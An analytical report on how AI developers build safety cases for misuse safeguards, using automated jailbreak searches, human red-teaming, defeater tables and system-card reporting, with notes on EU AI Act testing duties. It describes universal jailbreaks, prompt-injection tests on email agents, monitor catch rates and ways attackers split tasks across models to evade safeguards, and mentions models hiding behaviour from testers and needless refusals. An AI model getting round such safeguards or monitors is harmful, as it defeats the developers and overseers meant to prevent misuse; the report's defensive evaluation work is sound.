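Counting the people a safeguard stops can also be misleading, because the most patient attacker is probably the most dangerous. Suppose he has a 20% chance of causing harm once he gets through, and the other 99 attackers have a 0.1% chance each. Without safeguards, the expected number of attackers who cause harm is about 0.30. A 70-hour safeguard stops those 99 but only reduces the expected number to 0.20.

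If an automated search finds no jailbreak, the developer still can't tell which row of the table applies without knowing how long the search would have taken to find a jailbreak that a person could find in seven hours, or one that a person could find in 70.

### Keeping the estimate current after release

The developer in Clymer and colleagues' example follows three policies. It releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold. It keeps the red team working after release, with months to search and permission to look for jailbreaks online and on black markets. If an evaluation predicts that the risk will exceed the threshold, it strengthens the safeguards or restricts access within a month.

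To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulate a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes all the safeguards useless. People already working on a project keep their progress and continue at the speed of someone with an unprotected model. In their example, the risk takes three months to reach the threshold. The month starts when the developer identifies the problem, so the developer has about two months to notice it.

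The simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change the number of attempts. News of a working jailbreak might well attract people who would not otherwise have tried, which would shorten the three months.

Automated testing may be most useful at this stage. Software can attack the live product every day and quickly detect when an update has weakened it, which no human team could sustain. It will still miss a new kind of jailbreak that someone sells privately, so the developer also needs the black-market searches and a bounty.

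### Joining the claims

The finished case has three main claims: that the assistant adds serious risk only by helping novices along one route to harm, that the safeguards and policies keep that risk below the threshold, and that the safeguards will stay in place. Each depends on smaller claims, and automated tests help support some of these more than others.

| Claim | What automated tests can add | What else the developer needs |
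|---|---|---|
| Only novices on one route gain dangerous help | Almost nothing | Capability tests and expert judgement about other people and other routes |
| The test requests represent the project | Many repeated attempts at each request | Specialists to choose the requests |
| The tested safeguards are no stronger than the released ones | A cheap retest after every change | A record of every version that customers can use |
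| The red team does at least as well as a novice would | More attempts than a novice could afford | A direct comparison between the software and people |
| Bans cost attackers as much time as estimated | A count of the warnings an attack sets off | People who try to get around identity checks |
| The model behaves in tests as it does after release | Little | Evidence that it isn't hiding behaviour from its testers |
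| The developer can respond within a month | Early warning | Staff, practice drills and the authority to restrict access |

AISI points out that arguments from safeguards still rely on limits on the model's capabilities. For instance, the developer has to argue that the model isn't capable enough to cause harm intentionally.

The whole case is weaker than any single claim in it. If a developer is 95% confident in each of the seven claims, and its doubts about them are unrelated, it should be only about 70% confident that all seven are true. Conservative estimates can make up some of the difference by leaving a margin, so a small error in one claim may not push the risk over the threshold.

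### Who must prove what

Someone must decide whether the evidence in a safety case is good enough, and people disagree about what to assume when it is incomplete. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that US officials had no lasting system for making such decisions when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, and that they improvised.

Three days after the release, in June 2026, the government put export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted sibling, Mythos 5, after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, but it still trained a new classifier against the method. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic's account doesn't make clear whether it did so because of the comparison with other models or the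 new classifier.

#### Presume that a safeguard is breakable

Everyone should assume that a defence can be broken until strong adaptive attackers, including people, have tried and failed to break it. This view follows from Nasr and colleagues' call for testing by such attackers.

The best argument for this is that researchers have broken nearly every defence they seriously attacked. Suppose nine in ten safeguards of some kind are breakable. Nasr and colleagues' automated search missed 31% of the scenarios that people broke. If a search with that miss rate finds nothing, the chance that the safeguard is breakable falls only from 90% to about 74%. Getting it below 10% would take four independent searches that all found nothing, and repeated runs of one program are not independent.

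The presumption also makes sense because a weak test can refute a claim of robustness but can't establish it. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tests jailbreak defences with publicly circulating prompts not tailored to them. It argues that claims of robustness to adaptive attacks can't excuse a defence that fails these prompts. Developers can therefore use inexpensive automated tests to reject safeguards early, then run stronger, more expensive tests on those that remain.

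The main objection to this standard is that no safeguard may ever meet it. AISI has broken every system it reports testing, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. If a rule treats every breakable safeguard alike, a developer gets no credit for increasing the time an attack takes from ten minutes to 70 hours. Researchers are also still working out how to measure resilience to new attacks, which is why the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) doesn't recommend any combination of safeguards.

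The presumption works better if it specifies a level of effort. A reader could assume that a skilled attacker can defeat a safeguard within ten hours until people with that skill have tried for much longer and failed. This still leaves the burden of proof on the developer, but the developer can meet it.

#### Ask for evidence in proportion to the harm

Another view is that the amount of evidence should depend on how much harm a failure could cause. By the rule of three, showing that attacks succeed less than 1% of the time takes about 300 independent attempts with no successes. If another kind of misuse would do 10,000 times as much damage, keeping the expected harm per attempt equally low would take about three million. A single standard would therefore require too much testing for the less harmful misuse or far too little for the more harmful one.

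Engineers in other industries already work this way. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe safety integrity levels, which engineers set by assessing a risk and then deciding how much a protective measure must reduce it. They see a possible parallel in AI developers' capability thresholds, but point out that industry standards usually underpin integrity levels. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* is a step towards such standards. It recommends stricter safeguard requirements as a model's biological uplift increases, even within one capability tier, and sketches "safeguard levels" for different threat actors.

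This view is hard to apply to the worst harms. Feakins and colleagues note that if a release had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would seem to be infinite, and no amount of evidence would be proportionate. British safety regulation avoids this problem with the ALARP principle, under which a developer reduces a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" and may stop when further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. But somebody has to judge when the cost is grossly disproportionate, and a developer that estimates the harm from its own model is also setting its own burden of proof.

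For severe harms, tests may also be unable to provide the required evidence. Kaur's evidential ceiling limits what clean results can show about rare failures. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) draws on experience in safety-critical industries and similarly argues that decisions with very high stakes need more assurance than tests of a model's behaviour can give without a view of its inner workings. If this is right, the developer of a dangerous enough model has to find other evidence or restrict who can use the model, however many automated attacks have failed.

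#### Compare with what other models already allow

*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) defines misuse uplift as the advantage that a strong, guarded model gives an attacker over a weak model that answers anything. If the weak model can already do the task, the strong one provides no uplift. Anthropic made this argument in the Fable 5 dispute, reporting that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit in the Amazon report.

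Anthropic applies the same idea in its draft severity scale. Its example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw when it became public in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

The best argument for this standard is that blocking help people can easily get elsewhere does little to stop attackers and inconveniences legitimate users. Timm and colleagues point out that if one model refuses to help terrorists, they could look for another that will.

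However, the standard lets the developer with the weakest safeguards set the level of protection for everyone. Suppose ten developers offer models that give the same dangerous help. Each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would change nothing, yet withdrawing all ten would remove the danger. In FAR.AI's tests, random search found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 at an estimated $58 each. If that makes Grok 4.5's abilities the baseline, the standard gives other developers no reason to guard against misuse of any ability their models share with it.

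Other developers may also fix their safeguards, so a model that added no risk beyond theirs in June may be the easiest source of help for an attacker by December. A claim that relies on this comparison therefore needs a date and a list of the models compared. An attacker can also combine models, sending the hard but innocent-looking parts of a task to a strong model and the rest to a weak one, so the strong model can contribute a lot without giving any answer that looks dangerous.

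The comparison shows only that a particular failure would do little extra harm, which isn't evidence of robustness. A developer can reasonably use it to decide which requests its safeguards have to block. For those requests, the developer should gather more evidence when the potential harm is more severe, and should assume that a given amount of effort can break the safeguards until attackers have tried that hard and failed.

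### Objections to safety cases

Feakins and colleagues come from safety engineering, where safety cases originated, and think AI researchers use the term without following much of the method. They argue that in the AI literature, developers call a system safe to deploy because they "cannot find issues" at release. Engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions made throughout its design, and flight tests are only one step in the argument. Similarly, a developer could change a model's training data to limit what it learns about weapons.

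They criticize earlier work, including a 2024 paper also led by Clymer. The misuse example avoids part of this criticism because the developer keeps testing and responding after release. But it starts with a finished model that is already dangerous, and mentions filtering the training data only in an appendix. The criticism applies more strongly to a developer that relies mainly on automated results, because its argument is largely that it hasn't found problems.

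They also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a formality that confirms a decision somebody has already made. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has a related worry that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", and he thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development.

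One remedy is to have someone argue against the safety case. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case wrote three counter-cases, each arguing against a part of the case that its conclusion depended on. In one, they argued that the test results didn't justify the claim that the model lacked dangerous abilities. For misuse, someone might write a counter-case arguing that the attack program was too weak, and they should have the money to try a stronger one.

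A further objection is that the numbers look more precise than they are. Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, though they think it is generally better than no model. They add that very conservative estimates could amount to "crying wolf" and burden companies for no benefit. A developer should therefore publish a range of results and identify the inputs that would change its decision.

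A real safety case will probably be harder to write than the example. The talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* covers Anthropic's pilot report on a different risk, sabotage by its models. It describes how work on real deployments revealed constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed.

### What would defeat a case built on automated results

Safety engineers use "defeater" to mean a reason to doubt part of a safety case. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists the defeaters of a sample case in a table, with the part each one targets and whether anyone has resolved it. Some remain open, and the paper cautions against treating this as evidence that the case will fail. The same format suits a safety case that relies on automated attacks to show that novices can't misuse a developer's model.

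| Defeater | Claim it undermines | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled people break the same version within hours | The software found what attackers would find | Evidence that a novice would need far longer, and that the skilled people haven't shared their method |
| Someone publishes or sells a universal jailbreak | Attackers have to pay the measured cost | A fix that survives new attacks, or restricted access until there is one |
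| The developer trained the safeguards on the program's attacks | The result applies to unfamiliar attacks | Tests with attacks kept out of training |
| Customers can use a version that nobody tested | The test matches the product | A separate test of that version |
| A few answers outside the test set are enough to cause harm | The requests represent the project | New requests and a much lower limit on successes |
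| The model turns out to help trained specialists | Only novices gain dangerous help | A separate case that covers specialists |
| New accounts are cheap, or bans take days | Bans cost attackers as much time as estimated | A new test of the bans, and a new risk estimate |

Some defeaters show that the claim is false, while others only remove the reason for believing it. If a novice uses a published jailbreak to get the forbidden answers, the claim is false, and the developer has to restrict access or fix the safeguard. If the developer turns out to have trained on the test attacks, the safeguard may still be strong, but the developer has lost its evidence and needs to test again.

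The developer's claim also affects whether a finding defeats a safety case. AISI's universal cyber jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol would defeat a claim that Sol resists skilled attackers with inside information. A claim about novices with ordinary accounts could still hold if the jailbreaks stay private, but the developer could no longer support it by saying that no universal jailbreak exists.

### A narrower case that the evidence can support

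Comparisons are the easiest claims to support with automated results. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) treats a model's response to plain harmful requests and its resistance to jailbreaks as separate properties, because two systems can score alike on the first and differ greatly on the second. An earlier version of the benchmark tested each system both with and without attacks. A developer that does this for its old and new models, with the same attacks and judge, can use the results to support a claim that the new one resists those attacks better. This doesn't require an uplift model, but it also doesn't show that either system is safe enough to release.

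A developer can also make a limited claim about attackers. For example, the developer of a hypothetical Model X might claim that until 31 December, a person who spends up to $1,000 on random combinations of methods published before 1 September has at most a 5% chance of finding a universal jailbreak for the model's biology safeguards. To support this claim, the developer needs about 58 tries that find no such jailbreak for every try the attacker can afford. At the same prices, those tries would cost about $58,000. For an attacker with $10,000, the cost rises to about $580,000.

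The developer must also draw its attacks from the same published methods, run them against the version that customers use, confirm that they break a weaker model, and have people check the judge. The claim does not cover people who pick promising combinations from experience, as FAR.AI's expert did, or anyone who adapts an attack to Model X.

This claim could form one part of a larger safety case. It would cover people who copy published jailbreaks, and human testers would provide the evidence about skilled attackers. The claim might be enough by itself for a model that could do only modest harm. It lapses before 31 December if someone publishes a method that the search didn't include, and the developer then has to add the method and rerun the search before repeating the claim.

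## Reporting the tests in a system card

Outsiders usually read a developer's system card rather than its safety case. Every sentence in the card can be accurate and still leave readers unable to tell what claims the tests support.

Developers also differ in how they report their tests. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* compares two older cards. In its card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic gave success rates from campaigns of 200 attempts by an attacker using reinforcement learning. In its card for GPT-5, OpenAI reported how well the model resisted jailbreaks. VentureBeat considers both measures valid but incomplete. Because a success rate rises with the number of attempts, readers could not have used the two cards to rank the models.

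### What four releases of 2026 report

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers Astra, the first model OpenAI has rated Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in its risk framework. An appendix covers two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Anthropic's card for Fable 5 summarises internal and external red-teaming of the model's cyber safeguards. The hours for Fable 5 in the table come from Puresource News, a little-known site, so they are less reliable than the other figures.

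| Model | Test | Effort | Safeguards | Result | Developer's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Multi-turn attacks based on internal red-teaming | Several attempt limits | Off | Similar to GPT-5.5 | "Directional" only |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Automated search for universal jailbreaks | Over 700,000 GPU hours | On | Best attack solved 10% of CyberGym tasks, then 0% after fixes | The fixes stopped this attack |
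| GPT-5.6 Sol | Four private firms, using people and software | Over a month | On | Findings, but no count | OpenAI fixed all of them before launch |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | AISI's experts | Often hours per jailbreak | On | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round | OpenAI worked to fix those reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | Fixed prompts written by attacker models | Number of prompts not stated | Off | Refused 91.5% in cyber, 97.3% and 98.2% in biology | The robustness training works |
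| GPT-6 Astra | Multi-turn attackers kept out of training | Several attempt limits | Off | Better than earlier models | Promising evidence that robustness generalises |
| GPT-6 Astra | Replays and variations of old jailbreaks, and a search for new ones | 200,000 GPU hours for one part | On | Old ones failed, and the search found new ones | Fixes made, testing continues |
| GPT-6 Astra | SecureBio's biology requests | Number of requests not stated | On | Refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse | Higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's 66.2% |
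| GPT-6 Astra | Four private firms, using people and software | Not stated | On | No jailbreak met the severity criteria | Testing continues |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | The same kind of fixed prompts | Number of prompts not stated | Off | Refused 79.8% and 87.5% in cyber | Substantially more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Claude Fable 5 | Bug bounty and outside firms | Over 1,000 hours in the bounty | On | No universal jailbreak | Breaking the cyber safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" |

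The tests closest to real misuse, in which people attack the whole system, are reported with the fewest numbers. OpenAI gives 95% intervals for Astra's refusals of fixed prompts with the safeguards off, but it doesn't give the number of testers, hours or attempts for the firms that attacked Astra with its safeguards on.

OpenAI's compute figures for GPT-5.6 and Astra aren't comparable either. The 700,000 GPU hours for GPT-5.6 are the total for the search, while the 200,000 for Astra cover one measured part of the work and leave out the compute that the attacking models used. OpenAI adds that newer attackers such as GPT-Red achieve more with the same compute. The lower figure therefore isn't evidence that OpenAI tested Astra less.

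### What the GPT-5.6 conclusion rests on

OpenAI concludes that GPT-5.6's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Its explanation of how it determined this consists of threat models, descriptions of the safeguard layers and test results. OpenAI doesn't state how much risk would have been too much, or what result would have stopped the release. Readers have to work out which evidence matters by asking whether the conclusion would still hold without each piece.

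It would still hold without the jailbreak test in the card's robustness section. In that test, attackers probe the model, adapt and escalate over a conversation, with the production safeguards off. OpenAI scores it by the worst-case defender success rate. With a budget of *n* attempts, the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

This measure is strict, but it also magnifies the grader's mistakes. Suppose the grader wrongly flags 2.3% of harmless replies, as FAR.AI's judge did, and its errors are independent. A model that never gave harmful help would still have a defender success rate of only about 31% at 50 attempts (0.977^50 ≈ 0.31). OpenAI expects more variation at high budgets for this reason, and says the results are "directional rather than definitive". It concludes only that Sol performs much like GPT-5.5 and other recent models. This comparison can't show that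 the new safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI doesn't claim that it does.

The tests of the model's refusals don't support the conclusion either. Sol safely handled 94.3% of severe biology requests, down from 95.8% for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI calls a slight regression. The share of unsafe replies therefore rose by about a third, from 4.2% to 5.7%. Needless refusals of harmless biology requests fell from 8.3% to 1.1%. The model became more useful and a little less safe, which is a reasonable trade only if the other safeguards make up for the loss in safety.

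The next layer, the monitor, flagged 80.6% of high-risk cyber cases on OpenAI's difficult test set. That set mixes real traffic, cases from OpenAI's investigators and synthetic examples. None of these adapts to the monitor, so the figure doesn't measure how often a jailbreak would get past it. OpenAI also doesn't report a false alarm rate.

In the remaining tests, somebody attacked the complete system. The automated search ended with a clean result only against the attack OpenAI had just fixed, the private firms' findings are reported without a count, and AISI's result is evidence against the safeguards.

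These tests don't show that the safeguards are unbreakable, and OpenAI doesn't claim they do. It accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and aims to make an attacker spend "considerable time and effort" finding one. AISI's is the only published measure of that time, and it was often hours for experts with inside information. OpenAI expects account bans to add to the time and effort, but it reports no test of them. It also promises continuous automated red-teaming after release and a rapid response team, but gives no figures for how quickly the team finds and fixes a jailbreak.

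In cybersecurity, OpenAI's case for release appears to rest mainly on two arguments that aren't about robustness. OpenAI found that Sol and Terra couldn't carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on well-defended targets, so even a jailbroken model would fall short of the worst harms. It also judges that wide access to dual-use cyber abilities currently helps defenders more than attackers. Both are legitimate reasons to release a model, but if they are the main reasons, the release isn't evidence that the safeguards withstood attack. The internal report may contain a better argument about the safeguards, but outsiders can't check it.

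The card reports no comparable limit on capability for biology, so its conclusion has to rest on the layers of safeguards, the private firms' testing, and the expectation that refusals and bans will wear down someone who needs repeated help.

#### When the capability argument goes away

The capability argument that supports GPT-5.6 doesn't apply to Astra. OpenAI says that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. The safety case for Astra therefore has to depend more on evidence about safeguards than the one for GPT-5.6 did.

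Some of that evidence is stronger. None of the four private firms found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria, and old cyber jailbreaks produced no qualifying results on ExploitBench, a set of tasks in turning known vulnerabilities into working exploits. But OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. OpenAI made fixes and is still testing them. It doesn't report how many jailbreaks it found or how far the model's help went.

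The section on jailbreak testing in Astra's card also has no counterpart to the AISI section in GPT-5.6's card, so it leaves out the testers who had broken the previous system in every round and expected to do so again. The tests provide good support for OpenAI's headline comparative claim, that Astra is "significantly more robust than its predecessors." But the claim that the safeguards are sufficient for a Critical model is harder to check than the same claim was for GPT-5.6.

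### Gaps that recur

#### No denominator

OpenAI has begun to prepare for models that could help experts create new biological threats, and it gave red-teamers six stand-in tasks. It reports that its safeguards caught 93.5% of the key prompts, but it doesn't say how many there were. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 79% to 98% if the safeguards caught 29 of 31 prompts, and from about 93% to 94% if they caught 2,900 of 3,100.

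A reader can sometimes estimate the number of prompts if the card reports a confidence interval. The Astra card gives a 95% interval of 53.9% to 64.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol's refusal rate of 59% on the fixed cyber prompts. The half-width *w* of the interval is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), so *n* is about *p*(1 − *p*) × (1.96/*w*)². With *p* at 0.59 and *w* at 0.051, there were about 360 prompts.

Independent researchers often say early on how many requests they tested. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tests Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, using four families of automated attack. It names its open-source software, HackAgent, which others can run.

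Even a system card with careful counts may give them only for automated tests. In September 2026 OpenAI launched dots, agents built on Astra that handle email and other tasks without waiting for instructions. OpenAI tested them for prompt injection, but the reporting problem is the same for misuse. GPT-Red wrote 16,600 malicious emails, which reached the agents in 100 runs, and none succeeded. In a second test, GPT-Red revised its emails after each failure and sent every new version to an agent that had seen no earlier attack. None of the 2,638 attempts succeeded.

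OpenAI gives no such counts for the people who attacked dots, though they did find problems. OpenAI changed the rules on when an agent must ask for confirmation and retested some of the scenarios. It says the remaining attacks typically need a lot of preparation and either very permissive instructions or advanced techniques. A reader who looked only at the numbers would see two zeros and miss the successful attacks described in the text.

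#### Effort without an outcome, or an outcome without effort

OpenAI reports that it spent 700,000 GPU hours searching for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and how strong the best one was. Readers would learn more from knowing when the search found each jailbreak, especially whether it was still finding new ones at the end.

OpenAI reports what the four private firms testing Astra found, but not how much effort they spent. If they found nothing, "no jailbreaks" would be an accurate report whether they had tested for ten hours or 5,000. By the rule of three, finding nothing in ten hours would be compatible with about one serious jailbreak every three hours, whereas finding nothing in 5,000 hours would put the upper bound at about one in 1,700 hours.

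If a system card reports the hours of testing and the outcome, readers can check whether they support the wording of its conclusion. Finding no universal jailbreak in the 1,000 hours that Puresource News reports for Fable 5 would be compatible with a rate of up to one every 333 hours. At that rate, someone as skilled as the average tester would have about a 62% chance of finding one in eight weeks of full-time work. Those hours alone don't establish Anthropic's conclusion that breaking the safeguards is "extremely difficult", and the Amazon researchers' bypass is evidence against it, though the conclusion may well be true.

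#### Comparison only with an earlier model

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference was larger in biology, where Astra refused 98.2% of the most severe prompts and Sol refused 10.3%.

In the card, OpenAI explains that Sol did so badly because OpenAI had told the attacker models to write prompts that would break earlier GPT models. That favours any newer model. Suppose two equally robust models each give harmful help on 10% of prompts, and their failures are unrelated. If a tester keeps only the prompts that broke the older model, the older one will refuse none of them and the newer one will refuse 90%.

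OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that it had not used to produce training data. This guards against Astra having learned to recognise the attacks, but it doesn't remove the bias, because that attacker also targeted earlier models. Astra also did better than its predecessors on the multi-turn test, which is a fairer comparison because its attackers respond to the model they are attacking.

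Comparing attack success rates between versions is also unreliable when the rules change. Anthropic says Fable 5.1's safeguards should block the same risky exchanges as Fable 5's, except that Fable 5.1 allows users to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Some requests that counted as successful attacks on Fable 5 would be ordinary use of Fable 5.1. The attack success rate could therefore fall without any safeguard getting stronger. To show that a safeguard has improved, a developer has to score both versions against the same list of prohibited help.

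Attacks can also succeed less often because a model refuses more requests in general. OpenAI warns that some of GPT-6 Luna's higher scores may reflect a tendency to refuse legitimate requests too. For SecureBio's test, it reports results on harmless biology requests as well as harmful ones. The system blocked 4.7% of the harmless requests with Astra, up from 1% with Sol.

#### Tests on another version

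OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol and Luna the same set of safeguards as the GPT-5.6 models. Its appendix on the two new models reports how often they refuse on their own, but doesn't report any red-teaming of the complete systems. Activation classifiers are specific to each model, so a test of GPT-5.6 Sol's classifiers is only indirect evidence about GPT-6 Sol's. If the earlier test results do apply to the new models, the jailbreaks AISI found apply too.

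When OpenAI put Astra into its new product, dots, it gave the agents cyber requests and compared how often the safeguards blocked them there and in Codex, its coding tool. For high-risk activity the rates were 87.5% and 85%. These would fit 35 and 34 of 40 requests, a difference of one, but OpenAI doesn't state the number tested. The comparison shows that the safeguards were working in dots, but not how they would respond to a jailbreak.

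The same model can also have very different safeguards for different customers. Astra completed 92% of requests to write a demonstration exploit under Daybreak Blue, a setting for vetted defenders, compared with 2.4% under the standard safeguards. Good results under the standard safeguards therefore don't show what someone could do with a vetted defender's stolen account.

*Claude Fable 5*, a web copy of that model's card, shows that Fable 5 performs much like the older Opus 4.8 on cyber evaluations, because the system switches to Opus 4.8 when its classifiers detect a cyber request. Someone who evades the classifiers gets a stronger model than these results reflect, so the card's results for Mythos 5, the less restricted sibling model, are a better guide to how useful a jailbreak would be.

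#### Outside findings in the developer's words

OpenAI wrote the public accounts of the testing that AISI and the private firms did on GPT-5.6. It was candid about AISI's results, but it still decided what to include. The sentence "all findings from this testing were mitigated" would be true whether the testers had found one minor problem or 50 serious ones.

A developer also decides what counts as a finding. For GPT-5.6, the private firms' attacks first had to produce forbidden output on several examples. For Astra, OpenAI first assessed how much forbidden help an attack unlocked, then how much of its ability the model kept. Both approaches are defensible, but a reader can't tell how many of the GPT-5.6 findings would have met the Astra criteria, or how many attacks on Astra narrowly missed them.

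Testers can reduce this problem by writing their own summaries, including their view of the final version. If a contract prevents them from publishing, the developer can print a short statement that the tester has approved. OpenAI comes close to this by passing on SecureBio's warning that a model's answers can vary greatly in risk. A refusal rate of 82.9% means that 17.1% of requests were not refused, and how serious those requests are matters more than the percentage.

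### What a developer can reasonably withhold

Some of these gaps are deliberate. OpenAI doesn't publish its scenarios for new biological threats because they could be hazardous, though it shared them with selected outside parties. Publishing a working jailbreak, or the exact wording of the rules a monitor applies, would help attackers. Even a breakdown of results by topic can help them, because it shows which topics the monitor covers worst. The GPT-5.6 card, for example, shows that the monitor caught fewer cyber cases than biology cases.

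A developer that learns of a jailbreak just before release may also have reason to withhold the details, because a fix may take weeks and describing the jailbreak in the card would invite people to look for it. But the developer can publish the number of unresolved findings immediately and the details later. OpenAI could do this in its cards, since it already adds dated results after release. It added GPT-Red's results to the GPT-5.6 card on 3 August, more than three weeks after publishing the card.

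These arguments cover much less than developers leave out. An attacker gains almost nothing from knowing that 22 testers worked for 1,450 hours.

| Detail | How it could help an attacker | What the developer could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Working prompts and methods | Ready for use | How many testers found, how long each took, and whether the fix survived new attacks |
| The harmful requests used in the test | Could outline a weapons project | How many there were, who chose them and how many answers count as success |
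| Monitor results for each narrow topic | Points to the weakest one | Results for each broad field, with the number of cases |
| Exact thresholds for banning accounts | Lets an attacker stay just below them | How long testers who tried to avoid bans kept their accounts |
| Number of testers, their hours and their access | Very little | The figures themselves |

A developer may leave details out of a system card to keep attack methods secret or to avoid embarrassment, and a reader can't tell which. An outside reviewer could read the internal report and state publicly whether the card summarizes it fairly, including whether it omits any result that would change a reader's view. The reviewer could do this without revealing any attack methods.

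A developer can also put the argument in a separate document. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports alongside its system cards, and uses one to discuss the threat from highly effective universal jailbreaks that are already public, with evidence on how available they are and how it deals with them. This is closer to a safety case than to a list of test results. It works best if the card lists which of the report's conclusions depend on which tests, since many people will read only the card.

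### Reporting a mixed record

Most honest test records are mixed. The usual temptation is to lead with the largest effort figure, describe the failures as fixed and end with a comparison to the last model. A better paragraph reports each result with its effort and the version tested, keeps the failures next to the successes, and draws a separate conclusion for each field. If the decision to release rests on something other than the safeguards, the paragraph should say so. In this example, the models and all the figures are invented:

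> We tested Model X with the safeguards that ordinary accounts will have at release, except where we say otherwise. Software tried 3,000 random combinations of published jailbreak methods and found no universal jailbreak, which we define as one that gets useful answers to at least 75 of our 100 test requests in a field. The same software found 41 for Model W, our previous model. When our staff checked 300 of the automated judge's verdicts, they found that it had missed 12% of the successes. Twenty-two hired jailbreakers then spent 900 hours on biology and 550 on cybersecurity, and the most persistent spent 110 hours. They could see our classifiers' labels and we did not ban their accounts, so ordinary attackers would probably need longer, but we have not measured how much longer. They found no universal jailbreak in biology, though the rate could still be as high as one per 300 hours. They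 found two in cybersecurity, after 35 and 60 hours. We have blocked both, but the testers have spent only 90 hours on the corrected version, which is too few to rule out another jailbreak every 30 hours. A government institute tested an earlier version and found a third cyber jailbreak in nine hours. It expects to find more, and we print its summary in full. We conclude that the biology safeguards will probably stop people who copy published methods, and will slow down skilled jailbreakers. We do not claim that the cyber safeguards will stop a skilled jailbreaker. We are releasing Model X mainly because, with its safeguards off, it failed all 20 of our simulated intrusions into defended networks, although 20 attempts cannot rule out a success rate of up to 14%.

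## Meeting legal requirements and standards for adversarial testing

Developers choose what to put in a system card, but in some places the law now limits their choice of what to test and what to tell a regulator. Some rules require a developer to attack its own safeguards, and some require it to let outsiders attack them. Others only require it to publish an account of whatever testing it chose to do, so a developer could comply by running a fixed list of prompts and describing that test truthfully.

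### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest requirements for general-purpose AI on models with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model", to identify and reduce systemic risks.

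Adversarial testing is therefore compulsory, but the article doesn't specify who or what must do the attacking. It doesn't rule out automated testing alone, though the developer would still have to show that its tests reflect the state of the art. That would be hard to show for a static prompt set, because researchers have repeatedly broken defences that did well against such sets. It would be easier to show for software that revises its attacks.

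The article also refers to the model, while a misuse robustness claim usually concerns the whole product. A developer could test the bare model thoroughly and still know little about how well the product's classifiers and account bans work.

Under Annex XI of the Act, the documentation for a model with systemic risk must include the evaluation results and, "where applicable", a detailed description of internal or external adversarial testing. The developer must give this documentation to regulators on request, but doesn't have to publish it.

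The Act doesn't clearly require outside testing. Recital 114, part of the preamble that guides how courts read the law, mentions "internal or independent external testing". The Decoder pointed this out when the first draft of the Act's code of practice went further, proposing "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment".

### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 allows developers to use a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until Europe publishes a harmonised standard. Independent experts wrote the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which covers models with systemic risk, commits signatories to safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)". Whether safeguards are sufficient depends on whether the remaining risk is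 acceptable, and each developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, subject to review by the regulator.

Signatories must also test whether their safeguards work, "at a breadth and depth appropriate" to how much they rely on those safeguards when judging a model safe enough. When OpenAI decided to release GPT-5.6, it could rely partly on the model's limited cyber abilities. It can't do so for the more capable GPT-6 Astra, so the Code would require deeper testing of Astra's safeguards.

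#### Automated testing under the Code

The Code gives automated evaluations as an example of "lighter-touch" checks, which developers run at set points between full assessments. These checks don't have to meet the Code's quality requirements for evaluations, though the full assessment before release does.

A full assessment must include open-ended testing and be internally valid, which a developer can show with large enough samples, measures of statistical power and a detailed reading of outputs. The testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities, including by getting past refusals, as the misuse actors in the developer's own risk scenarios.

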